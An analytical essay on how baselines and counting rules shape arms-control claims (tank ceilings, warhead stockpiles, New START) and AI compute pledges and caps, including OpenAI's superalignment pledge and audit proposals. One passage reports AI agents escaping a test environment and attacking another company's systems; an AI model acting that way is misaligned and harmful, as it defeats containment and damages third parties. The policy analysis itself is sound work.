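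After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its successors had to divide the obligation. They agreed on national ceilings at Tashkent in May 1992, and the treaty took effect in July. But the liabilities they declared in December 1992 fell short of the original Soviet figures by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured vehicles. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, declared no liabilities, though they reported more weapons than their ceilings allowed. They wanted credit for equipment destroyed in battle, which the treaty did not allow. By November 1994 the combined shortfall was 539 tanks and 1,394 armoured vehicles.

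Russia inherited the promise to destroy 14,500 items in the east and was slow to carry it out. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, another chapter of the Federation of American Scientists' inspection history, records little activity in 1992 and 1993 and only a slight increase afterwards. The American arms control agency complained to Congress twice in 1995. Six weeks before the deadline at the end of that year, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko announced that Russia would miss it because destruction cost too much. He asked for three more years and said the weapons were no threat because bad weather and lack of maintenance had ruined them.

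In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new Russian declaration with a deadline of 2000. Russia would display weather-damaged tanks and armoured vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open. Foreign experts could examine them at their own expense before Russia scrapped them. If these weapons had still been west of the Urals at the 1990 count, their owners would have had to eliminate them in front of inspectors by November 1995.

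## Nuclear warheads: reductions measured from the Cold War peak

Governments that report cuts in their nuclear warheads have no agreed date for the count, unlike the two alliances that counted tanks in 1990, so each can choose the year it measures from. The United States has published enough figures to show how much the choice matters.

In September 2023 the American stockpile held 3,748 warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The department compared this with the totals for 1967, when the stockpile was at its largest, and 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell. It also listed the total for every year since 1962, so readers can make comparisons with other years.

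| Baseline year | Warheads then | The 3,748 of 2023 are |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 (peak) | 31,255 | 88% lower |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 83% lower |
| 2007 | 5,709 | 34% lower |
| 2017 | 3,822 | 2% lower |
| 2021 | 3,713 | 1% higher |
| 2022 | 3,768 | 0.5% lower |

All of these are true. ExchangeMonitor's trade-press report on the same release, *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024), based its headline on the comparison with 2021.

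The latest years are a poor baseline because the small changes in the stockpile during them mean little. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, these changes came from warheads going in and out of the stockpile for maintenance, not from a government decision to enlarge or shrink the arsenal. The comparison with 2017 is more useful because it shows that a long decline had almost stopped. The stockpile shrank by 27,507 warheads after 1967, including 10,706 in the four years after 1989 and only 74 after 2017.

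Measuring from the peak obscures recent changes in the US stockpile. Rounded to a whole number, the stockpile was 88 per cent below its peak in every year from 2017 to 2023, even though it rose in some years and fell in others. If the United States added 1,000 warheads, the stockpile would still be 85 per cent below its peak.

### The dispute over Article VI

The percentages matter diplomatically because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The article doesn't specify a number of warheads, a deadline or a baseline, so governments argue about progress without an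 agreed starting figure.

The American government has usually measured its reductions from the Cold War. When it published its stockpile in 2021, the State Department highlighted the same falls of 88 and 83 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* noted that the total was only 72 warheads lower than in 2017 and called that reduction "mediocre". The United States (2026) told the treaty's review conference on 1 May that it had eliminated thousands of nuclear weapons since the 1990s.

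There is a good case for measuring from the peak, because the cuts since then were real. The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, and a 2017 baseline would give it almost no credit for doing so. The hypothetical state that disarmed early objects to a late baseline for the same reason.

But the American stockpile peaked in 1967, before the treaty. By the end of fiscal year 1970 it had fallen to 26,008 warheads, so about a fifth of the reduction since 1967 was not due to Article VI. A new promise to cut 20 per cent from the 1967 level would allow 25,004 warheads, more than six times the number the United States had in 2023.

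States without nuclear weapons ask for further reductions, which only a recent baseline can measure, but they rarely argue about base years directly. A conference paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on the nuclear-weapon states to agree on concrete measures and targets, with public reporting, for further cuts in the global stockpile. States without nuclear weapons are still meeting their own obligations, and they can reasonably expect more recent cuts in return than those of the early 1990s. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, similarly said in May 2026 that it was wrong for nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their obligations if they neglected their own, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

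China prefers to compare the size of arsenals. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts the American and Russian share of the world's warheads at about 86 per cent. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo accused a country with "the largest nuclear arsenal" of trying to shift its special responsibilities onto others (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). He plainly meant the United States. In 1973, China had objected on similar grounds to equal percentage cuts in military budgets.

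China's argument is a reason for larger powers to cut first, but it does not justify China enlarging its own stockpile. Article VI also calls for an early end to the nuclear arms race. Because its stockpile is growing, China cannot show a reduction from any baseline.

None of these figures can show whether a state complies with Article VI, because the duty is to negotiate. A state could negotiate sincerely for years and keep every warhead, or it could cut its arsenal unilaterally. But for judging what a government has done recently, its stockpile at the previous review conference is a much better baseline than its Cold War peak.

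### Deployed, stockpiled and retired

The American stockpile of 3,748 warheads includes both active and inactive warheads. Active warheads are ready for use or soon could be, while inactive ones no longer contain tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and needs regular replacement. The U.S. Department of Energy excludes retired warheads, which no longer function, from the stockpile even while they are intact. New START, the American–Russian treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, had an even narrower scope.

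| Type of warhead | In the US stockpile figure? | In the New START count? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, on a deployed missile | yes | yes |
| Strategic, for a deployed bomber | yes | by formula, one per bomber |
| Strategic, in storage as a reserve or spare | yes | no |
| Non-strategic (shorter-range) | yes | no |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | no | no |

About 2,000 retired American warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 2023. Including them brings the total to roughly 5,750, about 82 per cent below the 1967 stockpile. The 1967 figure also excludes retired warheads, so if any were awaiting dismantlement then, the true fall was somewhat larger.

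Governments dismantle warheads years after retiring them, so they can announce the same warhead twice, first as a cut in the stockpile and later as a weapon destroyed. Between September 2020 and September 2023, the United States dismantled 405 warheads, but its stockpile fell by only two because nearly all of the 405 had left it earlier.

Outsiders also know less about the retired warheads than about the stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated the 2023 stockpile to within 40 warheads, but its estimate of 1,336 retired warheads was about a third too low because it did not expect dismantlement to slow so much. The United States dismantled only 69 warheads in 2023. At that rate it would need 29 years to dismantle the rest, though it had averaged more than three times as many a year over the previous seven years.

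Dismantling even one type of warhead can be very slow. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, dismantling all 400 W84 warheads took about 15 years. Dismantlement also serves weapons production, since the new warheads that the United States is building depend on parts from old ones.

### How a warhead leaves a treaty count

Under the nuclear treaties, a state could remove a warhead from the count by taking it off its missile and storing it in a depot, whereas the Soviet army had to move tanks east of the Urals to remove them from the tank count.

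In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. They did not agree on what counted as a warhead, and neither had to destroy any. The United States counted only warheads that were on missiles or at bomber bases and ready for use.

Suppose a state has 100 missiles with three warheads each, and it removes two warheads from every missile and stores them. Its count of deployed warheads falls by two-thirds, from 300 to 100, but it still owns 300 and can put the stored ones back if the treaty lapses.

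From September 2003 to September 2009, the American stockpile fell by 4,914 warheads, a deeper cut than the treaty required. The United States dismantled 2,288 warheads in the same period, so at least 2,600 of those removed from the stockpile were still intact in September 2009.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Its rules for counting warheads on missiles were more accurate than those of an earlier treaty, START I, which assigned a set number to each type of missile, whatever a particular missile carried. Under New START, the two governments declared the real number on each missile. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, provided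 the inspectors could still see how many there were.

These inspections could confirm that a missile carried one warhead rather than three, but the treaty did not limit the other two if they were in storage. TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed this among the treaty's gaps and noted that a country could deploy stored warheads relatively quickly. The United States had a stockpile of 3,748 warheads and a ceiling of 1,550, so about 2,200 were outside the limit.

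The two sides counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. Counting every weapon the bombers could carry would have overstated the number deployed.

Under the formula, the treaty count differed greatly from the number of weapons available. A state with 1,500 warheads on missiles and 50 bombers would have a count of 1,550, which is the ceiling, because each bomber counts as one warhead. But it could arm 2,300 weapons if each bomber could carry 16 and it had enough bombs in store. If it retired 100 missile warheads and built 100 bombs for its existing bombers, its count would fall by 100 while its arsenal stayed the same size.

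The rule was tolerable between two countries that both had large bomber forces and regarded bombers as too slow for a surprise attack. But subtracting a New START figure from a START I or Moscow Treaty figure does not give the true reduction, because part of the difference comes from the counting rules.

### Britain's higher ceiling

In 2010 the British government promised to lower its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. According to the Arms Control Association, that would have been 65 per cent below the Cold War peak, so the peak would have been a little over 500. In 2021 the government announced that it would raise the ceiling to 260. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that Britain has about 225.

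| Compared with | Warheads | A stockpile of 260 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War peak | about 514 | 49% lower |
| Estimated present holdings | about 225 | 16% higher |
| Ceiling promised in 2010 | 180 | 44% higher |

In 2021, Britain withdrew a promised cut of about 45 warheads and allowed an increase of about 35. A minister could truthfully say both before and after that decision that the country had far fewer warheads than in the Cold War.

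Britain's higher ceiling allows it to have more warheads but does not prove that it has built them. The government stopped publishing its number of operational warheads when it raised the ceiling, so others can't easily check. The case also shows that a ceiling does little to constrain a state that can change it alone. By contrast, the Soviet Union would have needed the consent of 21 other governments to raise its tank ceiling in 1991.

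The UK government's *National Report on Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, submitted to the treaty's members that year, described Britain as "strongly committed to full implementation". The next report, the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), covers 2022 to 2026, a period that began after Britain had raised its warhead ceiling. Doughty (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the report demonstrated Britain's commitment to its obligations.

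### What survives of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legal limits on American and Russian nuclear forces for the first time in decades. President Donald Trump said the same day experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

Negotiators of a successor to New START would have to work from old data. The two governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. On 28 February 2023, Russia gave formal notice that it was also suspending data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to NTI.

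In the last full data exchange under New START, Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads and the United States declared 1,420, as of 1 September 2022. When the treaty expired, those figures were more than three years old, and no inspector had checked a missile for more than five years.

The figures have probably not changed much. According to NTI, the State Department's yearly reports found no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Russia was one warhead under the limit in 2022, so loading a single extra missile could have put it over. A successor treaty with a percentage cut might be able to use the 2022 declarations as its baseline, but only if each side trusted that the other had not added warheads since.

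The United States and Russia could each draw up a current baseline of the other's launchers, but not of its warheads. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty* notes that satellites and other remote means still work well for monitoring missile silos, submarines and bombers, while the ability to monitor deployed warheads is deteriorating without inspections.

The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* suggests freezing launchers at present levels, a baseline that other states could check from a distance. It puts those levels at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, and 96 for France and Britain together. A freeze would still let a state put three warheads on a missile that now carries one. The figure for China also includes empty silos, which China could fill without breaking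 the freeze. Negotiators would have to decide how to count these silos, as Hughes had to decide how to count half-built battleships in 1921.

In September 2025 Russia offered to respect New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. The offer would have been worth accepting because it would have restrained both sides. Without inspections, though, the United States could have checked the launcher limits far better than the warhead limit.

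The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Reporting at the 2026 Review Conference

Without treaty data, other states depend more on what each nuclear power chooses to publish. As of May 2026, the latest public American stockpile figure was for September 2023. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size, according to the VietNamNet news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. If France stops disclosing the size, its peak may be easier to establish than its present level.

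Many states without nuclear weapons wanted the review conference in New York that spring to make reporting more demanding. The five nuclear-weapon states already submit national reports in a format they adopted in 2013. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* describes a late draft that would have required each of them to defend its report in its own session at every review conference. Other governments could have sent questions in advance, such as why Britain measured its progress from the Cold War rather than from its 2010 promise.

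The final draft was much weaker. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the discussions would take place only in the next review cycle, in a "private plenary", and no longer had to be interactive. InDepthNews reported that the draft also dropped a requirement for "equal" transparency among the nuclear-weapon states. According to the United Nations, it also dropped criticism of expanding arsenals and references to a successor to New START. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the text.

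The conference did not adopt even the weaker version. The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme, and on 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, declined to put the document forward. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process, which covered reporting, as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed it, with China arguing that the draft was a package, and Viet found no consensus.

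It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The next will meet in 2031, and until then the nuclear-weapon states can still choose the baseline year for measuring their progress.

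## Promises about the share of a company's compute

Governments reporting their warhead cuts can pick whichever baseline year suits them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, named a baseline date when it made a promise about compute on 5 July 2023, but it didn't say how much compute it had secured by then. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to solve the problem within four years.

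No law required OpenAI's pledge, and the company gave no outsider the right to check it. The pledge set a minimum, whereas the arms-control promises set maximums. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a low baseline and a wide definition of safety research, while a government limiting its tanks gains from a narrow definition of a tank.

### How much is 20 per cent?

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. At the top, in the sentence that introduces the team, it says the compute will go "to this effort". Further down, it says the compute will go to the problem of superintelligence alignment "over the next four years", and that it expects many teams to contribute.

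Reporters described the promise differently. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. The Decoder, in *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, wrote of "today's secured computing power". According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a source familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

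Suppose a company has 100 chips when it makes such a pledge and doubles its fleet every year. It runs 100 chips in the first year and 800 in the fourth, and uses 1,500 chip-years of compute over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Chip-years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
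| 20% of the original fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original fleet, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives safety research fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" are evidence against the reading in the first row, because they fix the baseline in July 2023. Even on the second row's reading, the safety researchers' 20 chips are a fifth of the fleet in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth. A frozen baseline holds a state that promised a reduction to the same limit however much it builds, but it lets a company's promised minimum become a smaller share of its compute as the company grows.

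"Secured" is unclear too. It could mean only the chips in use, or it could also include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. The navies of 1921 had a similar disagreement about half-built ships. If the invented company had another 50 chips on order, its baseline on the broader reading would be 150 chips, and a fifth of that would be 30.

At the launch, Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI did not give an absolute figure, a unit or a schedule, so nobody outside the company could tell how large the amount was.

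### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn of Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had lacked compute from the start.

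These sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's public statement supports their account. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, which summarises a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of compute.

That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they also asked what steps the company was taking or, if it did not plan to reach 20 per cent, what percentage it was spending. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) summarised the promise as 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety-related research "over multiple years", but OpenAI's letter kept the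 old baseline, the resources the company "had secured" in 2023. Altman added in a post, which NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reproduces, that the 20 per cent was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

The original announcement partly supports the reply, because it mentioned many teams. But in it OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20 per cent, it has widened the scope of its promise.

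OpenAI seems to have broken the promise as most readers of its first paragraph would have understood it. Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the promise as literally worded, because the wording lets it leave most of the compute until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027.

### From a safety minimum to a limit on capabilities

By 2026 the argument had shifted from how much compute companies should give to safety to how much they should use to make models more capable. At the end of July, employees of American AI companies published an open letter asking their government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people signed it. The signatories mainly worried that AI systems would soon do most of the research that improves AI. "Pacing" means delaying when developers reach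 a given level of capability.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took up the call on 12 September. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he cited a July incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. As a first step, he proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies.

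According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would not start the initial training of its next main model until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security teams. The delay may well be costly and sincere, but its baseline is Anthropic's own schedule, which outsiders can check no better than a navy's plans for ships it has not begun. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time.

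### Log, classify, publish, audit

In the same month, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a way to make such promises checkable, which they call verified compute allocation disclosure. Each company would regularly report what it used its compute for, and an independent auditor would check the report.

The company would first log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who ran it, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the data, with links to any further jobs it started. For a customer's request, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the exchange later fed into training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit and use both AI systems and people to sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. It would also estimate how much of its chip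 capacity was idle.

It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

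They illustrate the result with two allocations for an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64 | 19 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer use | 19 | 51 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The capabilities share, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66 to 20 per cent without the company switching anything off. The company serves more than twice as many customers, or uses more computing power to serve them, and nearly triples its safety research.

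Larsen and Dean also consider a stricter share cap of 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that, starting in January 2027, it would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving their successors. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent disaster and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable regime. They write that they are not very confident in any single detail, since they published quickly.

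### A share of a growing fleet

Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 66 per cent of them, or 660,000, for capabilities R&D. A total of 1 million is realistic for a leading developer. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* compares roughly 1.2 million H100s to Anthropic's compute.

A 15 per cent cap would cut the company's compute for capabilities R&D by 77 per cent, to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The limit would then rise as its chip fleet grew.

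| Chip fleet (H100-equivalents) | Capabilities R&D at 66% | Allowed under a 15% share cap | A fixed ceiling of 150,000, as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 660,000 | 150,000 | 15% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,320,000 | 300,000 | 7.5% |
| 4,400,000 | 2,904,000 | 660,000 | 3.4% |
| 8,800,000 | 5,808,000 | 1,320,000 | 1.7% |

When the fleet reaches 4.4 million, the company is back at 660,000 and has kept its promise throughout. In general, a company that used a share *s* before a cap of *c* returns to its old level once its fleet has grown by a factor of *s*/*c*. If the fleet multiplies by *g* each year, this takes ln(*s*/*c*) / ln(*g*) years. With *s* at 66 per cent and *c* at 15 per cent, it takes about 44 months for a fleet that grows by half each year, 26 months for one that doubles and 16 months for one that triples. Outsiders can only estimate how fast a given company's fleet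 is growing, because the companies do not publish audited chip counts.

Even when the company has 4.4 million chips, the cap limits its capabilities R&D to less than a quarter of the 2.9 million chips it would otherwise use. A share cap therefore delays growth in R&D compute. If a company's fleet doubles each year, its R&D compute stays about two years behind where it would have been without the cap, for as long as that growth continues. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay in capabilities is of the same order of magnitude.

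A ceiling in absolute units would hold the company at 150,000 however many chips it bought. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute as the first of several layers of restrictions, and prefers such limits to a pause. Over several years, a fixed ceiling is much stronger than a promise about share. It also becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should, since the amount it allows falls in the table from 15 per cent of the fleet to less than 2 per cent.

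The share cap has one advantage over the tank ceilings, which is that a company cannot raise its limit by running more R&D before the starting date. The limit depends only on the current fleet. The company can raise it by buying chips, but every 100 new chips allow only 15 more for R&D, and it must find customers, safety projects or some other use for the remaining 85.

That condition favours companies with many customers. A start-up without customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or devote them to safety research. A company with five times as many chips could also do five times as much R&D under the same percentage. In 1973, China made a similar complaint about equal percentage cuts in military budgets. If the aim is to delay progress for a year or so, the share cap seems good enough. For a longer delay, the rule should add a ceiling in H100-equivalents and apply whichever limit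 is lower.

Either limit also depends on an accurate count of the company's chips. Suppose the company conceals 200,000 of its million chips and uses them all for R&D. It shows the auditor 120,000 R&D chips out of 800,000, exactly 15 per cent, while its true share is 32 per cent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that auditors must verify a company's inventory as well as its allocation. The inventory would have to include compute the company rents.

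### What counts as capabilities R&D

A defence ministry could lower its budget by having the science ministry pay for its laboratories. An AI company could similarly lower the share of compute it reports under one heading by moving computing jobs to another, and it would not even have to change who pays for them.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as any compute that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that serves these purposes. They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute it reports under other headings.

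The UN experts of 1976 defined military activity partly by intention. A test based on effects is better for a compute limit, because a company can sincerely intend a project as safety research and still end up with a more capable model.

Larsen and Dean's definition would restrict some useful safety work that also advances capabilities. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. An AI system that could do alignment research that well could probably do other AI research too. The compute spent on building it would have counted towards OpenAI's 20 per cent safety pledge, but under Larsen and Dean's definition most of it would count against a 15 per cent cap on capabilities. The alternative is to let the company decide which of its projects are mainly about safety, and a company under pressure from rivals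 would put many projects in that category.

Customer use raises a similar problem, because a company may serve a customer and later train a model on the exchange or a paraphrase of it. The same computation then earns revenue and produces training data. Larsen and Dean count this portion as capabilities compute, which is why their first allocation is 66 per cent rather than 64. Under some customers' contracts, the company keeps no record of what they send, so the log would contain only the amount of text and the auditor would have to classify those jobs from indirect evidence. Lifland adds that auditors would have to make sure that the company does not disguise its own research as customer use or conduct it through other companies' models.

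The R&D limit depends on whether the total includes idle chips. The imaginary company has 70,000 of them. Its limit is 150,000 chips if the 15 per cent applies to the whole fleet, and 139,500 if it applies only to chips in use. Counting idle chips gives a company a reason to keep old hardware it no longer needs, so a share of compute used is the safer measure. An auditor would still have to check that the chips reported as idle are idle.

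### How large an error could remain

Larsen and Dean write that logging and a simple audit would not be enough against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. This figure is an estimate, and no company has yet tested the system.

A 6 per cent error matters much more if it is a percentage of the whole fleet than if it is a percentage of the reported R&D figure. If it is 6 per cent of the R&D figure, the company might really be using 159,000 H100-equivalents instead of 150,000, which hardly matters. If it is 6 per cent of the fleet, the company might be using 210,000, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows but still less than a third of the 660,000 it used before. An audit with the larger error could confirm a large cut but could not settle a dispute over whether a company was using 15 or 18 per cent of its fleet for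 R&D.

One check is for each report to describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities really served capabilities, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent did, the chance falls to 45 per cent, though such a project would almost certainly appear over a year of fortnightly reports. The tank inspections of 1990 relied on the same arithmetic. In both cases the inspector has to recognise the problem when it appears, and a company that writes its own project descriptions can make this difficult.

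Larsen and Dean also worry about unplanned errors. Staff who know the company must stay under 15 per cent will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its favour. Executives may lie too, or employees may conceal work from them. A published figure that carried real liability would at least give the chief executive and the board a reason to check it themselves.

### Minimum shares for customers and published research

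The AI Futures Project had suggested a different rule in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on outside customers, for example 70 per cent, and another minimum share on safety research, for example 25 per cent. With those figures, at most 5 per cent would be left for everything else, including capabilities R&D.

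The company would have to publish all the code and results from projects in the second category, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether those projects were really about safety. The company could still do capabilities research there, but its competitors would benefit from it. This removes the incentive to mislabel work without requiring anyone to agree on the label. The drawback is that any resulting advance in capabilities would become available to everyone, including developers in countries the rule does not cover.

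These minimums are also shares of the company's total compute, so the amount left for capabilities R&D grows with the fleet. The company with 1 million H100-equivalents could use 50,000 for capabilities R&D. It would be back to its old 660,000 once its fleet reached 13.2 million, which would take a little under four years if the fleet doubled every year. The two example percentages also leave too little room for idle chips. If 7 per cent of the fleet stood idle, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, the company would be running only 93 per cent of it, but the two minimums add up to 95 per cent. The shares would have to apply to compute in use.

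Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the capabilities of the leading models, then raise the minimum percentages if progress was faster than it wanted or lower them if progress was slower. These adjustments would correct for the growth of the fleet and for better algorithms, which let a company do more with the same chips. But they would require a reliable measure of capability and a government willing to act on it.

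The group also lists alternatives that do not divide up compute. One would let companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. Another would cap risk, for instance at less than 1 per cent existential risk per month as judged by independent assessors. Lifland argued in November that auditors would need compute disclosures to enforce nearly all such rules, since a company could otherwise break them on unmonitored chips.

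### A limit on the model instead of the compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November 2026. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

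Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over those tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

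The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability its models typically gave the correct token rose from about 37 to 45 per cent.

A perplexity limit needs no compute baseline, so it does not depend on how many chips a company had in January 2027, how fast its fleet grows or how it labels its research. Better algorithms cannot get around the limit because they show up in the score. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* by the blogger thezvi. He was not sure perplexity was exactly the right measure, but he thought it was much better than compute alone because a large part of companies' acceleration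 comes from using compute more efficiently.

The developers would have to agree on a test instead. They now use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total log-loss of 50. If one tokenizer cuts the sentence into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the first model scores 2.0 per token and the second 2.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, just as the standard ton replaced the navies' separate measures in 1922. But different training data can still make one company's model look better on one kind of text. Pachocki himself lists comparison across companies as a difficulty, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, and Microsoft's AI chief has raised the same objection.

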